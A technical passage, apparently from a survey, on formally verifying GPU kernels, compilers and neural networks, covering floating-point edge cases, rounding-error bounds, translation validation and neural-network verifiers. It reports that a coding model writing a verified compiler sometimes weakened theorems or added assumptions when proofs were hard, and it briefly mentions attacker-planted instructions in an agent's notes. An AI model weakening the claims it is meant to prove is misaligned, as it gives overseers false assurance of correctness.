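Floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, +0 and −0. They count as equal in comparisons, but 1 divided by +0 is infinity and 1 divided by −0 is minus infinity. One Opus 5 kernel ended with a ReLU that replaced y with 0 if y < 0 and otherwise returned y. When y was −0, which is not less than 0, the kernel returned −0 and the reference returned +0, so Lean rejected the kernel. The real numbers have only one zero, so the kernel would have passed a proof over the reals.

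Opus 5 then tried the test y ≤ 0, which matches the reference for every input, but the automation couldn't prove that it does. The version that later passed returned positive numbers and NaN unchanged and turned everything else into +0.

The NaN case came from GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax kernel, which found the largest score with the CUDA function fmaxf. Given NaN and 2, fmaxf ignores the NaN and returns 2, but the reference's maximum returns NaN. The kernel failed in all five rounds. It would still have passed a proof over the reals, because NaN isn't a real number.

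Browne, Lee and Salvi count this as a genuine discrepancy. The two maxima do differ, but the final outputs probably don't. In an ordinary implementation exp(NaN) is NaN, so the sum of the exponentials and every output in that row are NaN whichever maximum the kernel uses. The proof can't use this argument because it treats exp as opaque, so exp(NaN) could be an ordinary number.

### A worst-case bound for a sum

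Instead of requiring identical bits, a proof can limit how far the computed result may be from the exact one. Suppose a kernel adds x₁, …, xₙ one at a time, and write ŝₖ for the computed total after k terms. Then ŝ₁ = x₁, and each addition introduces one rounding error:

ŝₖ = (ŝₖ₋₁ + xₖ)·(1 + δₖ), where |δₖ| ≤ u

For three terms, multiplying out gives

ŝ₃ = x₁(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃) + x₂(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃) + x₃(1 + δ₃)

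With n terms, each xᵢ is multiplied by at most n − 1 such factors. Their product differs from 1 by at most (1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. If (n − 1)u < 1, this is no more than

γₙ₋₁ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

So if s is the exact sum,

|ŝₙ − s| ≤ γₙ₋₁·(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

Each term goes through at most n − 1 additions in any order, so the same bound applies. Two kernels that add the same terms in different orders can therefore differ by at most twice the bound. For 256 + 1 + 1 in bf16, the bound on each kernel's error is (2/254)·258, or about 2.03, and the actual error in the worse order was 2.

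In a dot product, each multiplication adds one more rounding, so γₙ replaces γₙ₋₁ and the products replace the xᵢ. The longest dot products in the Qwen3 models that Chen examined have 12,288 terms, which makes γₙ about 0.00073 in Float32. Suppose the products are about 1 in size, with random signs. Their absolute values add up to about 12,288, so the error bound is about 9. But the positive and negative products mostly cancel, and their sum is typically around 111. The bound therefore guarantees the result only to within about 8%.

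If the kernel also adds in 16 bits, the bound is useless for even moderately long sums. For 1,024 terms in fp16, γₙ is already 1, which allows an error as large as the sum of the terms' absolute values. From 2,048 terms in fp16, or 256 in bf16, the formula no longer applies. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) says such bounds can be "entirely uninformative" for moderately large problems in these formats. The error reaches the worst case only if nearly every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. Driscoll and colleagues reject worst-case bounds for reordered tensor computations because such huge errors occur only for contrived inputs.

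### Tighter bounds

In 2019, Higham and Mary derived a smaller bound by treating rounding errors as independent random numbers with an average of zero. Most of the errors then cancel, and the bound grows with √n instead of n. For the dot product of 12,288 terms, allowing a one-in-a-million chance that the error exceeds the bound reduces the bound from 9 to about 0.56.

Rounding errors aren't random, and *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) notes that their average may not be zero. Shi gives an example in which they aren't independent either. A kernel rounds the number 1 + 3·2⁻⁹ to bf16, which gives 1 + 4·2⁻⁹, then multiplies 4,096 ones by it and adds the products. Every product has the same error of 2⁻⁹, so the total is off by exactly 8. A method that treats the errors as independent allows a total error of only 1.42 and would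 reject this correct kernel.

Shi's tool, numoracle, tracks which numbers share a rounding error, and in this example it allows an error of 17.1. The user supplies a reference program and specifies where the kernel rounds and to which format. Numoracle then calculates an error limit for each output on each test input.

Shi tested the method on 13 operations from three kernel libraries. On each of two GPUs, it raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels. On one of the GPUs, it detected 116 of 124 deliberately faulty kernels, while four methods with fixed tolerances detected 59 to 83. The method can also run without assuming that errors average zero, but this made the limits 2.2 to 4.4 times as wide for low-precision matrix multiplication and one loss function.

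These limits apply only to the tested inputs and depend on hardware assumptions that Shi could test but not prove. One such test showed that the matrix units on both GPUs tend to round towards zero, so numoracle uses a worst-case bound for their errors.

A library could use numoracle alongside a proof over the reals. Volta can show that a kernel computes the right formula for every input, and numoracle can check for the rounding faults that Volta ignores. Numoracle detected the layer normalisation bug in Liger-Kernel on all 40 test inputs and accepted the corrected version every time.

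## Verifying components that a compiler produced

Koska and colleagues wrote the PTX for their Lean proofs by hand, but compilers generate most of the code that runs on AI chips. A programmer can write a kernel in Triton, a language for operations on whole tiles of a matrix, and the compiler divides the work among threads, moves the data and places the barriers. To trust the result, an engineer can prove once that the compiler is correct for every program, or check its output each time it runs. Driscoll and colleagues checked the output when they ran Volta on kernels from the TileLang compiler.

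### Why compiler output is hard to annotate

Annotating the generated code by hand, as Schoolderman did for AVR assembly, is rarely practical. Take the integer dot product. Its source loop has a counter i, an accumulator acc and the invariant acc = S(i). An optimising compiler may delete i and keep only a pointer p, which starts at the address W of the weights. It may also handle four products per pass, with a separate running total for each. The invariant then becomes

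acc₀ + acc₁ + acc₂ + acc₃ = S(p − W)

together with a statement that p − W is a multiple of 4 and another about the pointer to the inputs. Someone would have to work this out from code without comments or variable names. The compiler also mixes instructions from different steps to hide delays, so there may be no separate blocks to specify. And the next version of the compiler may use eight totals, which makes the invariant wrong.

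### Proving the compiler once

The best-known compiler proved correct is CompCert, which translates most of C into assembly for ordinary processors. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes the proof, written in the proof assistant now called Rocq. The proof shows that the assembly code behaves only in ways the C program allows. A programmer who proves something about the C code therefore gets the same guarantee for the assembly without annotating it.

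In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues gave strong evidence that proving a compiler correct is worthwhile. They fed random C programs to several compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. In about six years of processor time testing CompCert, they found only a few errors, all outside its proved parts.

But each new optimisation in a proved compiler needs a new proof, and CompCert performs fewer optimisations than its unproved competitors. It also doesn't produce GPU code.

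### Checking each output

*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed proving that each program a compiler produces agrees with its source, instead of proving the compiler itself correct. Necula applied the idea to the GNU C compiler in 2000. Since 2021, a tool called Alive2 has done the same for LLVM, a compiler framework that Triton uses to produce PTX.

Alive2 can't require the two programs to be equal, because LLVM leaves the result of some operations undefined. It checks a weaker relation called refinement, which Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*. The optimised program must return the same result as the source program wherever the source program's result is well defined, and has more freedom elsewhere.

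For example, a compiler might replace x + 1 > x with "true". This is valid only if the addition carries a flag that leaves signed overflow undefined. Otherwise, adding 1 to the largest integer wraps around to the smallest, and the comparison is false.

Alive2 sends the whole comparison to an SMT solver, which can run out of time. It also handles only one integer size at a time, and it unrolls loops up to a fixed limit and ignores later iterations. Liao and colleagues built Trivet to get past these limits. An ordinary program first splits the proof into cases and completes the routine ones. A language model then writes a Lean proof or proposes a counterexample, and Lean checks every answer. Of 148 LLVM transformations, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 valid transformations that had fixed integer sizes and no loops. Trivet still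 supports only a restricted class of loops.

### When compilers and chips change every few months

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, a compiler that combines proofs covering all programs with checks on individual compilations. Claude Code wrote the compiler and its Lean proofs in 34 days. The steps that turn a program into plain assembly rarely change, so Claude Code proved them correct for all programs. The optimisations change often, so each one produces a certificate, a justification for the particular change it made to the program. A checker that has itself been proved correct then examines the certificate. If the checker rejects it, the compiler discards the optimisation and continues with the previous version, so a faulty optimisation can make the program slower but not incorrect.

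This let the model write and deploy a new rule for assigning registers within minutes. Finding proofs took far longer. Rinard reports that it used most of the model's working time and that the project "spent most of its time unverified". When a proof was difficult, the model sometimes weakened the theorem or added assumptions.

Neither approach catches a mistake in the machine model. At one point Axon stored values in x18, a register that macOS reserves. A test caught the error, but Rinard notes that a correctness proof could easily have missed it, because the model described the processor and not the operating system's rules. A follow-up paper, *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), describes an executable version of the machine model, proved to match the original, so that the model itself can be tested.

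For AI compilers, checking each output seems better than proving the compiler correct for any part that changes often. A new GPU instruction must be added to the machine model either way, but a proved compiler also needs a new proof of the code that generates the instruction. However, output checking must be repeated for every compilation, and it may reject correct code.

### Proving the rewrites

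Tensor compilers get much of their speed from a limited set of rewrites. Researchers can prove each rewrite once, and programmers can then combine them freely. One common rewrite, tiling, splits a sum of n terms into tiles of k terms each:

Σ f(i) for 0 ≤ i < n  =  Σ Σ f(k·a + b) for 0 ≤ a < n/k and 0 ≤ b < k

A compiler can split a loop that sums f(0) to f(n − 1) into an outer loop over a, from 0 to n/k − 1, and an inner loop over b, from 0 to k − 1, that adds f(k·a + b) to the total. This is valid if k divides n, because k·a + b then takes each value from 0 to n − 1 exactly once. If n = 10 and k = 4, rounding n/k down to 2 omits f(8) and f(9), while rounding up to 3 adds f(10) and f(11), which may read past the end of an array. A compiler that rounds up must therefore add the test k·a + b < n. In floating-point arithmetic, the code must also keep a single running total, so that the order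 of the additions stays the same.

*Verified Tensor-Program Optimization Via High-Level Scheduling Rewrites* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) proves rewrites of this kind as theorems in Rocq, so applying a series of them to a program also produces a proof that the result is equivalent to the original. *TensorRight* (2025) uses an SMT solver to automate such proofs for rewrites in XLA, Google's compiler for neural networks, and covers tensors of any size.

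GPU code also needs threads and barriers. Akeley, Ikarashi and Ragan-Kelley (2026), in *Exo-GPU*, treat these as annotations on an ordinary sequential program. The programmer starts with a simple program p₁ and transforms it step by step, using more than 60 rewrites from an earlier system, Exo. One of them swaps two neighbouring statements, and Exo allows it only if their effects commute. It can swap x := 1 and y := 2, but not x := 1 and y := x. The result is a chain of equivalences:

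seq(p₁) ≡ seq(p₂) ≡ … ≡ seq(pₙ) ≡ par(pₙ)

Here seq(p) is what p computes if a single thread runs it from top to bottom, and par(p) is what it computes on the GPU. Two loops over 32 threads show how these can differ:

```
for each thread i from 0 to 31:
    tmp := A[i]
for each thread i from 0 to 31:
    B[i] := tmp
```

CUDA gives every thread its own tmp, so B becomes a copy of A. If the program is read sequentially, tmp ends up holding A[31], and every entry of B gets that value. Exo-GPU rejects the program until the programmer declares 32 separate copies of tmp.

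Exo-GPU checks the last link of the chain by simulating the kernel without computing any numbers. Like Volta, it tracks which threads have synchronised with each earlier access to memory, but it also covers background copies and matrix operations.

The matrix multiplication that Akeley and colleagues built this way reached over 80% of the H100's theoretical peak speed on large matrices, and it sometimes beat NVIDIA's own library. The simulation took 2 seconds for square matrices of size 1,024, 16 seconds for 2,048 and 128 seconds for 4,096, and each run covers only one size. Two of the rewrites are a weak point in the chain, because Exo couldn't verify that the program never reads certain values written past the edge of a tile. The programmers marked both rewrites as unsafe and relied on their own judgement that they were correct.

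### An AI model in place of the compiler

In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra translate Triton kernels directly into PTX. Their system runs each translation on random inputs designed to provoke overflow and loss of precision, and checks that the outputs match the Triton version's within a tolerance. It can also require a proof from Volta that the two versions are equivalent. Across 22 kernels, the model's code ran between 0.83 and 3.34 times as fast as the Triton compiler's.

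Requiring a proof removed most of the advantage. The table gives speeds relative to Triton on NVIDIA's B200.

| Kernel | Tests and Volta proof | Tests only |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matrix times vector | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Matrix multiplication | 0.24 | 1.03 |
| FlashAttention | 0.78 | 1.37 |
| Convolution | 0.77 | 1.35 |

Volta didn't support the newer instructions that make these kernels fast, so the model had to avoid them. Costa and colleagues then added support for many of them, which increased Volta from 42,000 to 60,000 lines of code. The extended version verified what the model wrote without this restriction for ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten kernels from recent papers. However, Costa and colleagues don't claim that their extension is sound, so its results are weaker evidence than those of the original Volta.

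Some of the model's tricks are correct for reasons that Volta can't express. In one, the code rearranges the bits of several floating-point numbers so that integer order matches floating-point order, then finds the maximum with an integer instruction. Volta can't represent the rearrangement because it treats the values as real numbers, which have no bits.

A model can also work inside the compiler's rules. *Interactive Compiler Scheduling by Navigation* (2026) presents Voya, which offers the model only steps that can lead to a valid program. The result inherits the compiler's guarantees, but the model can't use optimisations that the compiler's language can't express.

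All this assumes there is a source program to compare with. *LARK* (2026) points out that many AI-written kernels have none, only a high-level description in another language, so translation validation doesn't apply to them directly. Someone must first turn the description into a formal specification.

### From PTX to the chip

A proof about PTX doesn't cover the machine code that the chip runs. NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, translates PTX into machine code, reordering instructions and assigning registers. NVIDIA keeps the assembler's source code secret and publishes little more than a list of the machine instructions, so outsiders can't easily prove properties of the final bytes the way Amazon does for ARM and x86. Under NVIDIA's PTX manual, ptxas may also merge a multiplication and an addition unless the code specifies how to round each one. A bit-for-bit proof that assumes two separate roundings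 may therefore not hold on the chip.

The circuits that run machine code can also be verified. *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation* (Lee, 2026) presents a small GPU called Mangrove and proves in Rocq that it follows its instruction set, RISC-V with added instructions for managing groups of threads. The proof shows that the specification allows everything an outside observer could see the circuits do, even though the circuits overlap and reorder instructions that the specification carries out one at a time. This guarantee applies only to programs without data races, and kernel verifiers try to prove that a program has none.

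To connect software and hardware, Lee also proved the correctness of a 22-instruction kernel that adds two arrays, A and B, of N numbers each. The precondition requires, among other things, that the output array C doesn't overlap A or B and that the index can't wrap around. The postcondition is C[i] = A[i] + B[i] for every i below N. The combined theorem is that if the host computer loads the data correctly, it will download the correct sums.

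Mangrove has only one core and no data cache. The proof assumes that the arithmetic units, such as the adder, are correct. Lee ran the design on a reprogrammable chip, but used an unverified compiler to produce the circuit. On a benchmark dominated by arithmetic, Mangrove completed about twice as many instructions per cycle as Vortex, an open-source GPU with nearly the same instruction set, but ran at about half the clock speed. No comparable public proof exists for NVIDIA's chips.

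### Networks compiled from a program

A compiler can also produce a network's weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They wanted networks with known inner workings, on which researchers could test tools for interpreting trained ones. One of their programs reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x":

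```
is_x  := (letter = "x")
prevs := for position i, select all positions j ≤ i
frac  := average of is_x over prevs
```

The following hand-built version for strings of four letters uses the same idea. The network represents each position by six numbers. One is 1 if the letter is x and 0 otherwise, four mark the position, and one is an empty slot for the answer. An attention layer then gives each pair of positions a score, applies softmax to the scores in each row, and uses the results as weights in an average. The line "select all positions j ≤ i" becomes this matrix of scores:

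```
         j=1   j=2   j=3   j=4
i=1       20     0     0     0
i=2       20    20     0     0
i=3       20    20    20     0
i=4       20    20    20    20
```

Two more weights, both equal to 1, make the layer average the x markers and write the result to the empty slot.

The specification is that the answer at position i is k/i, where k is the number of x's among the first i letters. If m is the number of x's after position i, the network computes

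yᵢ = (k·e²⁰ + m) / (i·e²⁰ + 4 − i)

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the later letters still have a tiny influence. For the string "axxa", the first answer is about 0.000000004 instead of 0. Subtracting k/i gives

yᵢ − k/i = (i·m − k·(4 − i)) / (i·(i·e²⁰ + 4 − i))

Since k is at most i and m is at most 4 − i, the numerator is at most i·(4 − i) in size. The error is therefore at most 3/e²⁰, or about 0.000000006. The possible answers at any position are at least 1/4 apart, so rounding to the nearest one always gives the exact fraction. Float32 rounding adds errors of roughly 0.0000001, which is far too small to change which answer is nearest.

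This proves the task claim for one set of weights, which is possible because the program supplies a specification. Attempting the proof would also reveal a wrong weight. If the bottom-left 20 were 0, the output at position 4 would not depend on the first letter, and "xaaa" would give about 0 there instead of 1/4. Testing all 16 patterns of x's would work too, but the same argument covers strings of 100 letters, which have 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, too many to test.

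Tracr has not been proved correct, so a user who needs certainty would have to check each network it produces, as in translation validation. Lindner and colleagues also used gradient descent to compress some compiled networks into fewer dimensions. This changes the weights, so a compressed network would need a new proof.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to programs with loops in *ALTA*. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) worked in the opposite direction in *Learning Transformer Programs*, training networks under constraints that let them convert the learned weights into a readable program. An engineer can inspect such a program to see what the network learned to do, but still needs a separate specification to check whether that is correct.

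## Treating a trained network as a program to be verified

A network that Tracr compiles comes with a source program, which can serve as its specification. Ordinary training produces only weights. A trained network is still a program, though, if an engineer fixes the weights as constants. The engineer can then write a precondition P for the inputs and a postcondition Q for the outputs, and ask a verifier to prove

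for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(F(W₀, x))

F is the function that the architecture defines, and W₀ is the trained set of weights. For a steering controller, P might describe all readings with an obstacle closer than five metres, and Q might require that the controller not steer towards it. General-purpose verifiers can handle a network with two neurons but fail on most networks with even a few hundred.

### A network with two neurons

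The smallest useful example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the claim is that f ≤ 1. Written as a program, the network is

```
a := x1 − x2
if a < 0: a := 0
b := x2 − x1
if b < 0: b := 0
f := a + b
```

A neuron is active if ReLU passes its value on unchanged, and inactive if it replaces a negative value with 0. Dijkstra's rule for branches splits the proof at each "if", so two neurons give four cases, one for each combination of active and inactive.

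| First neuron | Second neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active: x₁ ≥ x₂ | Active: x₂ ≥ x₁ | x₁ = x₂, so f = 0 |
| Active: x₁ ≥ x₂ | Inactive: x₂ < x₁ | f = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Inactive: x₁ < x₂ | Active: x₂ ≥ x₁ | f = x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Inactive: x₁ < x₂ | Inactive: x₂ < x₁ | Impossible |

The claim holds in every case, so the proof is complete. It also holds in Float32, because rounding a number that is at most 1 never gives a result above 1. If the claim were f ≤ 0.9, the second case would fail, and the solver could return x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 as a counterexample.

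Within each case, f is a linear expression and all the conditions are linear inequalities, which solvers handle quickly, but the large number of cases makes verification difficult.

### Why the cases multiply

Each additional ReLU doubles the number of combinations. Ten ReLUs give 1,024, and 300 give about 2·10⁹⁰. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that an ordinary SMT solver may end up trying every combination.

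The kernel proofs avoided this problem even though they also involved maxima. A GPU can compute ReLU with a single maximum instruction, so the code doesn't have to branch. In a kernel proof, the same maximum appears in the code and in the specification, so the prover can match the two without determining which number is larger. The claim f ≤ 1 contains no ReLU to match, so the prover has to work out what each neuron does.

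*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that no method is likely to avoid the difficulty entirely. To find an input that violates a property of a network with ReLUs, a verifier has to determine whether any input satisfies one set of linear constraints while its output satisfies another. The paper showed that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

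The argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not p" is 1 − p, and one ReLU is enough to compute "p or q or r":

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

For each clause, the result is 0 if all three values are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The network adds the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for networks could therefore also solve these puzzles quickly.

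Since the inputs are numbers, the construction also has to exclude values between 0 and 1. For example, no true-or-false values of p, q and r satisfy all eight possible clauses on them, but if p, q and r are all 0.5, all eight results are 1. Manino and colleagues point out that the condition Katz and colleagues used doesn't exclude such values, and instead use x = ReLU(2x − 1), whose only solutions are 0 and 1.

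*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired this gap and another in the original proof, so the theorem stands. It also showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. But the problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, regardless of the number of inputs, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

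NP-completeness describes the worst case, so practical networks could be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tried general-purpose solvers on networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs. The solvers had four hours for each of eight simple problems, which involved checking whether an output could reach a certain value. Z3 and CVC4 solved none of them, and two other SMT solvers solved two each.

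Reluplex, the solver Katz and colleagues designed for ReLUs, answered all eight questions in at most 93 seconds each. It puts off splitting into cases for as long as possible.

### How software verifiers do on network code

NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a more recent benchmark by Manino and colleagues, tests eight general-purpose verifiers on 912 C programs. Each program accepts any input that meets a precondition, runs a piece of network code and checks a postcondition. The largest networks have about 170,000 parameters. The verifiers work without human help, and each had 15 minutes per program. They averaged 11% correct and 3% wrong verdicts, with large differences between categories.

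| Category | Programs | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions, such as ReLU | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions, such as exp | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with limited sensitivity to their inputs | 108 | 10% | 0% |
| Networks that encode logic puzzles | 96 | 8% | 4% |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 7% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks, which correct errors in their input | 80 | 6% | 4% |
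| Controllers trained by reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Networks that estimate probabilities | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The success rate falls from 42% for single layers to 10% or less for whole networks. The single layers have only 2 to 10 numbers each. Only one tool, CBMC, solved any of the controllers, which have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. About a quarter of CBMC's verdicts across the whole benchmark were wrong.

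Many wrong verdicts came from programs that call functions such as exp, whose code the verifiers don't have. When Manino and colleagues supplied that code, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25. But CBMC also solved slightly fewer programs correctly, probably because it had more code to analyse.

ESBMC solved 162 programs in this test and gave no wrong verdicts. It solved all 12 networks for logic puzzles with five variables and 4 of the 12 for puzzles with eight variables, but it ran out of time on the rest, including all the networks for larger puzzles.

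Benchmarks like this have made the tools more reliable. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) presented a first version with 32 networks and 607 properties, and several developers then corrected their verifiers. On the newer benchmark, the 2023 version of ESBMC gives 295 wrong verdicts and the 2024 version gives none.

Progress in solving more programs has been less steady. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs but got ten wrong. The 2026 version got none wrong but solved only 114 and left the other 798 undecided.

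NeuroCodeBench 2.0 is now part of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers. Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* that 61 verifiers for C took part, with 36,402 C tasks. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* (2026) lists the network programs as one of eight sets in the category for floating-point code.

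In the SV-COMP (2026) results, this category has 1,400 tasks and a maximum score of 2,371. A version of ESBMC came first with 1,009 points. CBMC, which ran without active support from its developers, scored −785 because the competition deducts points for wrong answers. These scores don't show how well the tools did on networks alone.

### A proof for one set of weights

Faster solvers would help, but trained networks also lack some of the conditions that made the assembly proofs practical, such as fixed code. A network with W₀ built in is a fixed program only until someone retrains it. In the two-neuron example, raising the first neuron's weight for x₁ from 1 to 1.01 makes the claim false, because the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 then give 1.01.

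Repairing a network by retraining also invalidates every earlier proof about it, because retraining can change every weight. When a programmer fixes a bug in ordinary code, by contrast, the contracts of all the unchanged functions remain valid. Katz and colleagues found an input for which one ACAS Xu network violated a required property, and the plan was to correct this by retraining. Any earlier proofs about that network would then have to be redone, and for one of the ACAS Xu properties Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per network.

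### Finite, but too large to search

A network on a computer has a finite number of possible states, and its loops run a known number of times, so a verifier could in principle try every input.

Testing every possible input is practical for a network with a single input. Manino and colleagues ran their polynomial networks on every Float32 number in the training range to find the largest error. But there are about a billion Float32 numbers between 0 and 1, so the two-neuron example has about 10¹⁸ possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 36 years, while the proof by cases has four short steps. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with one byte per pixel, has 2⁶²⁷² possible values.

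Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that verification remains NP-complete when the network computes with a fixed number of bits, so storing numbers in fewer bits doesn't remove the difficulty either.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe puts it outside NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the specifications, which could describe individual bits, and not to quantisation itself. If the precision is fixed in advance, the problem is NP-complete even with such specifications.

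### Nothing to write between the layers

Schoolderman's longest routine has 611 lines of assembly, and the proof was feasible because those lines form seven meaningful steps. After each step, the prover kept only a short statement, for example that certain registers hold |Aₗ − Aₕ|.

The two-neuron network also computes an absolute difference, since f = |x₁ − x₂|. The first neuron measures how far x₁ exceeds x₂, and the second measures how far x₂ exceeds x₁. Someone who knows this can write an assertion between the hidden layer and the output:

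a ≤ 1 ∧ b ≤ 1 ∧ (a = 0 ∨ b = 0)

This alone implies that a + b ≤ 1, so the prover no longer needs the inputs or the first layer. Without the last part of the assertion, the prover could conclude only that f ≤ 2.

In a larger trained network, the boundary between two layers is just as convenient for an assertion, but nobody knows what to write there. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers with an average of 50 ReLUs each, so halfway through, the rest of the program depends only on about 50 numbers. The values these numbers can take together can always be described exactly, but the description may need a separate clause for every combination of active and inactive neurons, which brings back the exponential number of cases. A useful assertion has to be much shorter and still imply the postcondition.

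Training only adjusts weights to reduce an error, so a trained network has no planned steps like the seven in the assembly program. Katz and colleagues considered manual reasoning about large networks impossible because the networks' structure makes them "incomprehensible to humans". Verifiers built for neural networks derive assertions automatically, usually as numerical bounds, but simple bounds on each neuron cannot express relationships such as a = 0 ∨ b = 0.

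AI systems that write proofs don't remove this obstacle by themselves. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still worked on the intermediate specifications for xv6, which they could do because xv6 has a design that people understand.

The logic-puzzle networks in NeuroCodeBench show how knowing what neurons represent can make verification easier. Some of their hidden neurons each output 1 if a particular clause is false and 0 if it is true. Someone who knows this can settle a puzzle with eight variables by trying 256 combinations of true and false. The verifier ESBMC, which was given only the arithmetic, failed on eight of the 12 networks of that size.

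### Could interpretability supply the meanings?

Interpretability researchers try to find out what the parts of a trained network compute. If they discovered that a neuron measures how far x₁ exceeds x₂, a verifier could use that as an intermediate assertion. Nobody would have to trust the explanation, because the verifier must prove the assertion before using it. A wrong explanation, like a bad loop invariant, would make the proof fail, but it couldn't make a false claim pass.

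This is a serious reply, and researchers have built some proofs this way for very small networks. The difficulty is that an assertion must hold for every permitted input, while explanations of trained networks are usually approximate. Suppose training had produced slightly different weights:

f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.98·x₁)

The old description of the two neurons is still nearly right, but the assertion that one of them is always 0 is false, because both output 0.01 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.99. A corrected assertion could allow the second neuron to exceed its ideal value by up to 0.02, but that would prove only that f ≤ 1.02. The original claim, f ≤ 1, is still true for this network, though the approximate description isn't precise enough to prove it.

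In a deep network, such errors pass through all the later layers and can grow. An explanation that is right for 99% of inputs is even less useful for this purpose, unless someone can describe the exceptions and handle them separately.

Even perfect explanations would leave the postcondition to be written, and they wouldn't provide a formula for a good answer to a question.

### Agents with memory and tools

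The discussion so far has assumed that the program has a clear boundary. For a neural controller, engineers can extend that boundary to include the vehicle by adding equations for its motion. It is harder to draw a boundary around an AI agent, which runs a language model in a loop, carries out commands in the model's output, and returns the results to the model as input.

The agent's behavior therefore depends on the web pages it reads, the software it starts and the people who reply to its messages, and no one has equations for these. If the agent writes and runs a script, part of the program didn't exist when the proof was finished.

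Many agents also save notes and read them later, so their behaviour can change even when their weights don't. A proof could in principle treat the notes as an input and cover all possible notes, just as a kernel proof covers all possible weights. But few useful guarantees about a language model would hold for every possible note, including instructions planted by an attacker.

The engineer could restrict the notes with an invariant, such as "the notes never contain instructions from a web page". Every pass through the agent's loop would then have to preserve it. Since the model writes the notes, showing this would require a proof about the model's output, which is the problem the invariant was supposed to make easier.

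## Using verifiers built for neural networks

A general-purpose verifier may have to examine every combination of active and inactive neurons. Verifiers built for neural networks first compute a rough bound on the output, which takes little more computation than running the network a few times. They split the problem into cases only where that bound is too loose.

### Intervals and straight lines

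The two-neuron network computes f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) for inputs between 0 and 1, and the claim is that f ≤ 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each number in turn. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, and f lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. For f to reach 2, both ReLUs would have to return 1 for the same input. That can't happen because one difference is the negative of the other, a relationship that separate intervals don't record.

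Linear bounds do. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

Using this line for both neurons gives

f ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, which proves the claim without any case split.

In general, if a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the upper line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

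Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on ReLU(z). In a deep network, the verifier starts from the output and replaces the ReLUs with such lines, layer by layer, until the bound is a linear expression in the inputs. It then finds the largest value of that expression by setting each input to its highest value if its coefficient is positive and to its lowest if it is negative. Like Dijkstra's weakest-precondition calculation, this one runs backwards from the claim, but it uses an approximation instead of an exact condition.

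### Splitting only where the bound is too loose

Linear bounds aren't always tight enough. Take the network with slightly different weights, f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.98·x₁), for which f ≤ 1 is also true. The second neuron's input now lies between −0.98 and 1, so the two lines give

f ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − 0.98·x₁ + 0.98)/1.98

At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the right-hand side is about 1.005. That neither proves nor refutes the claim, since the true value of f there is only 0.02.

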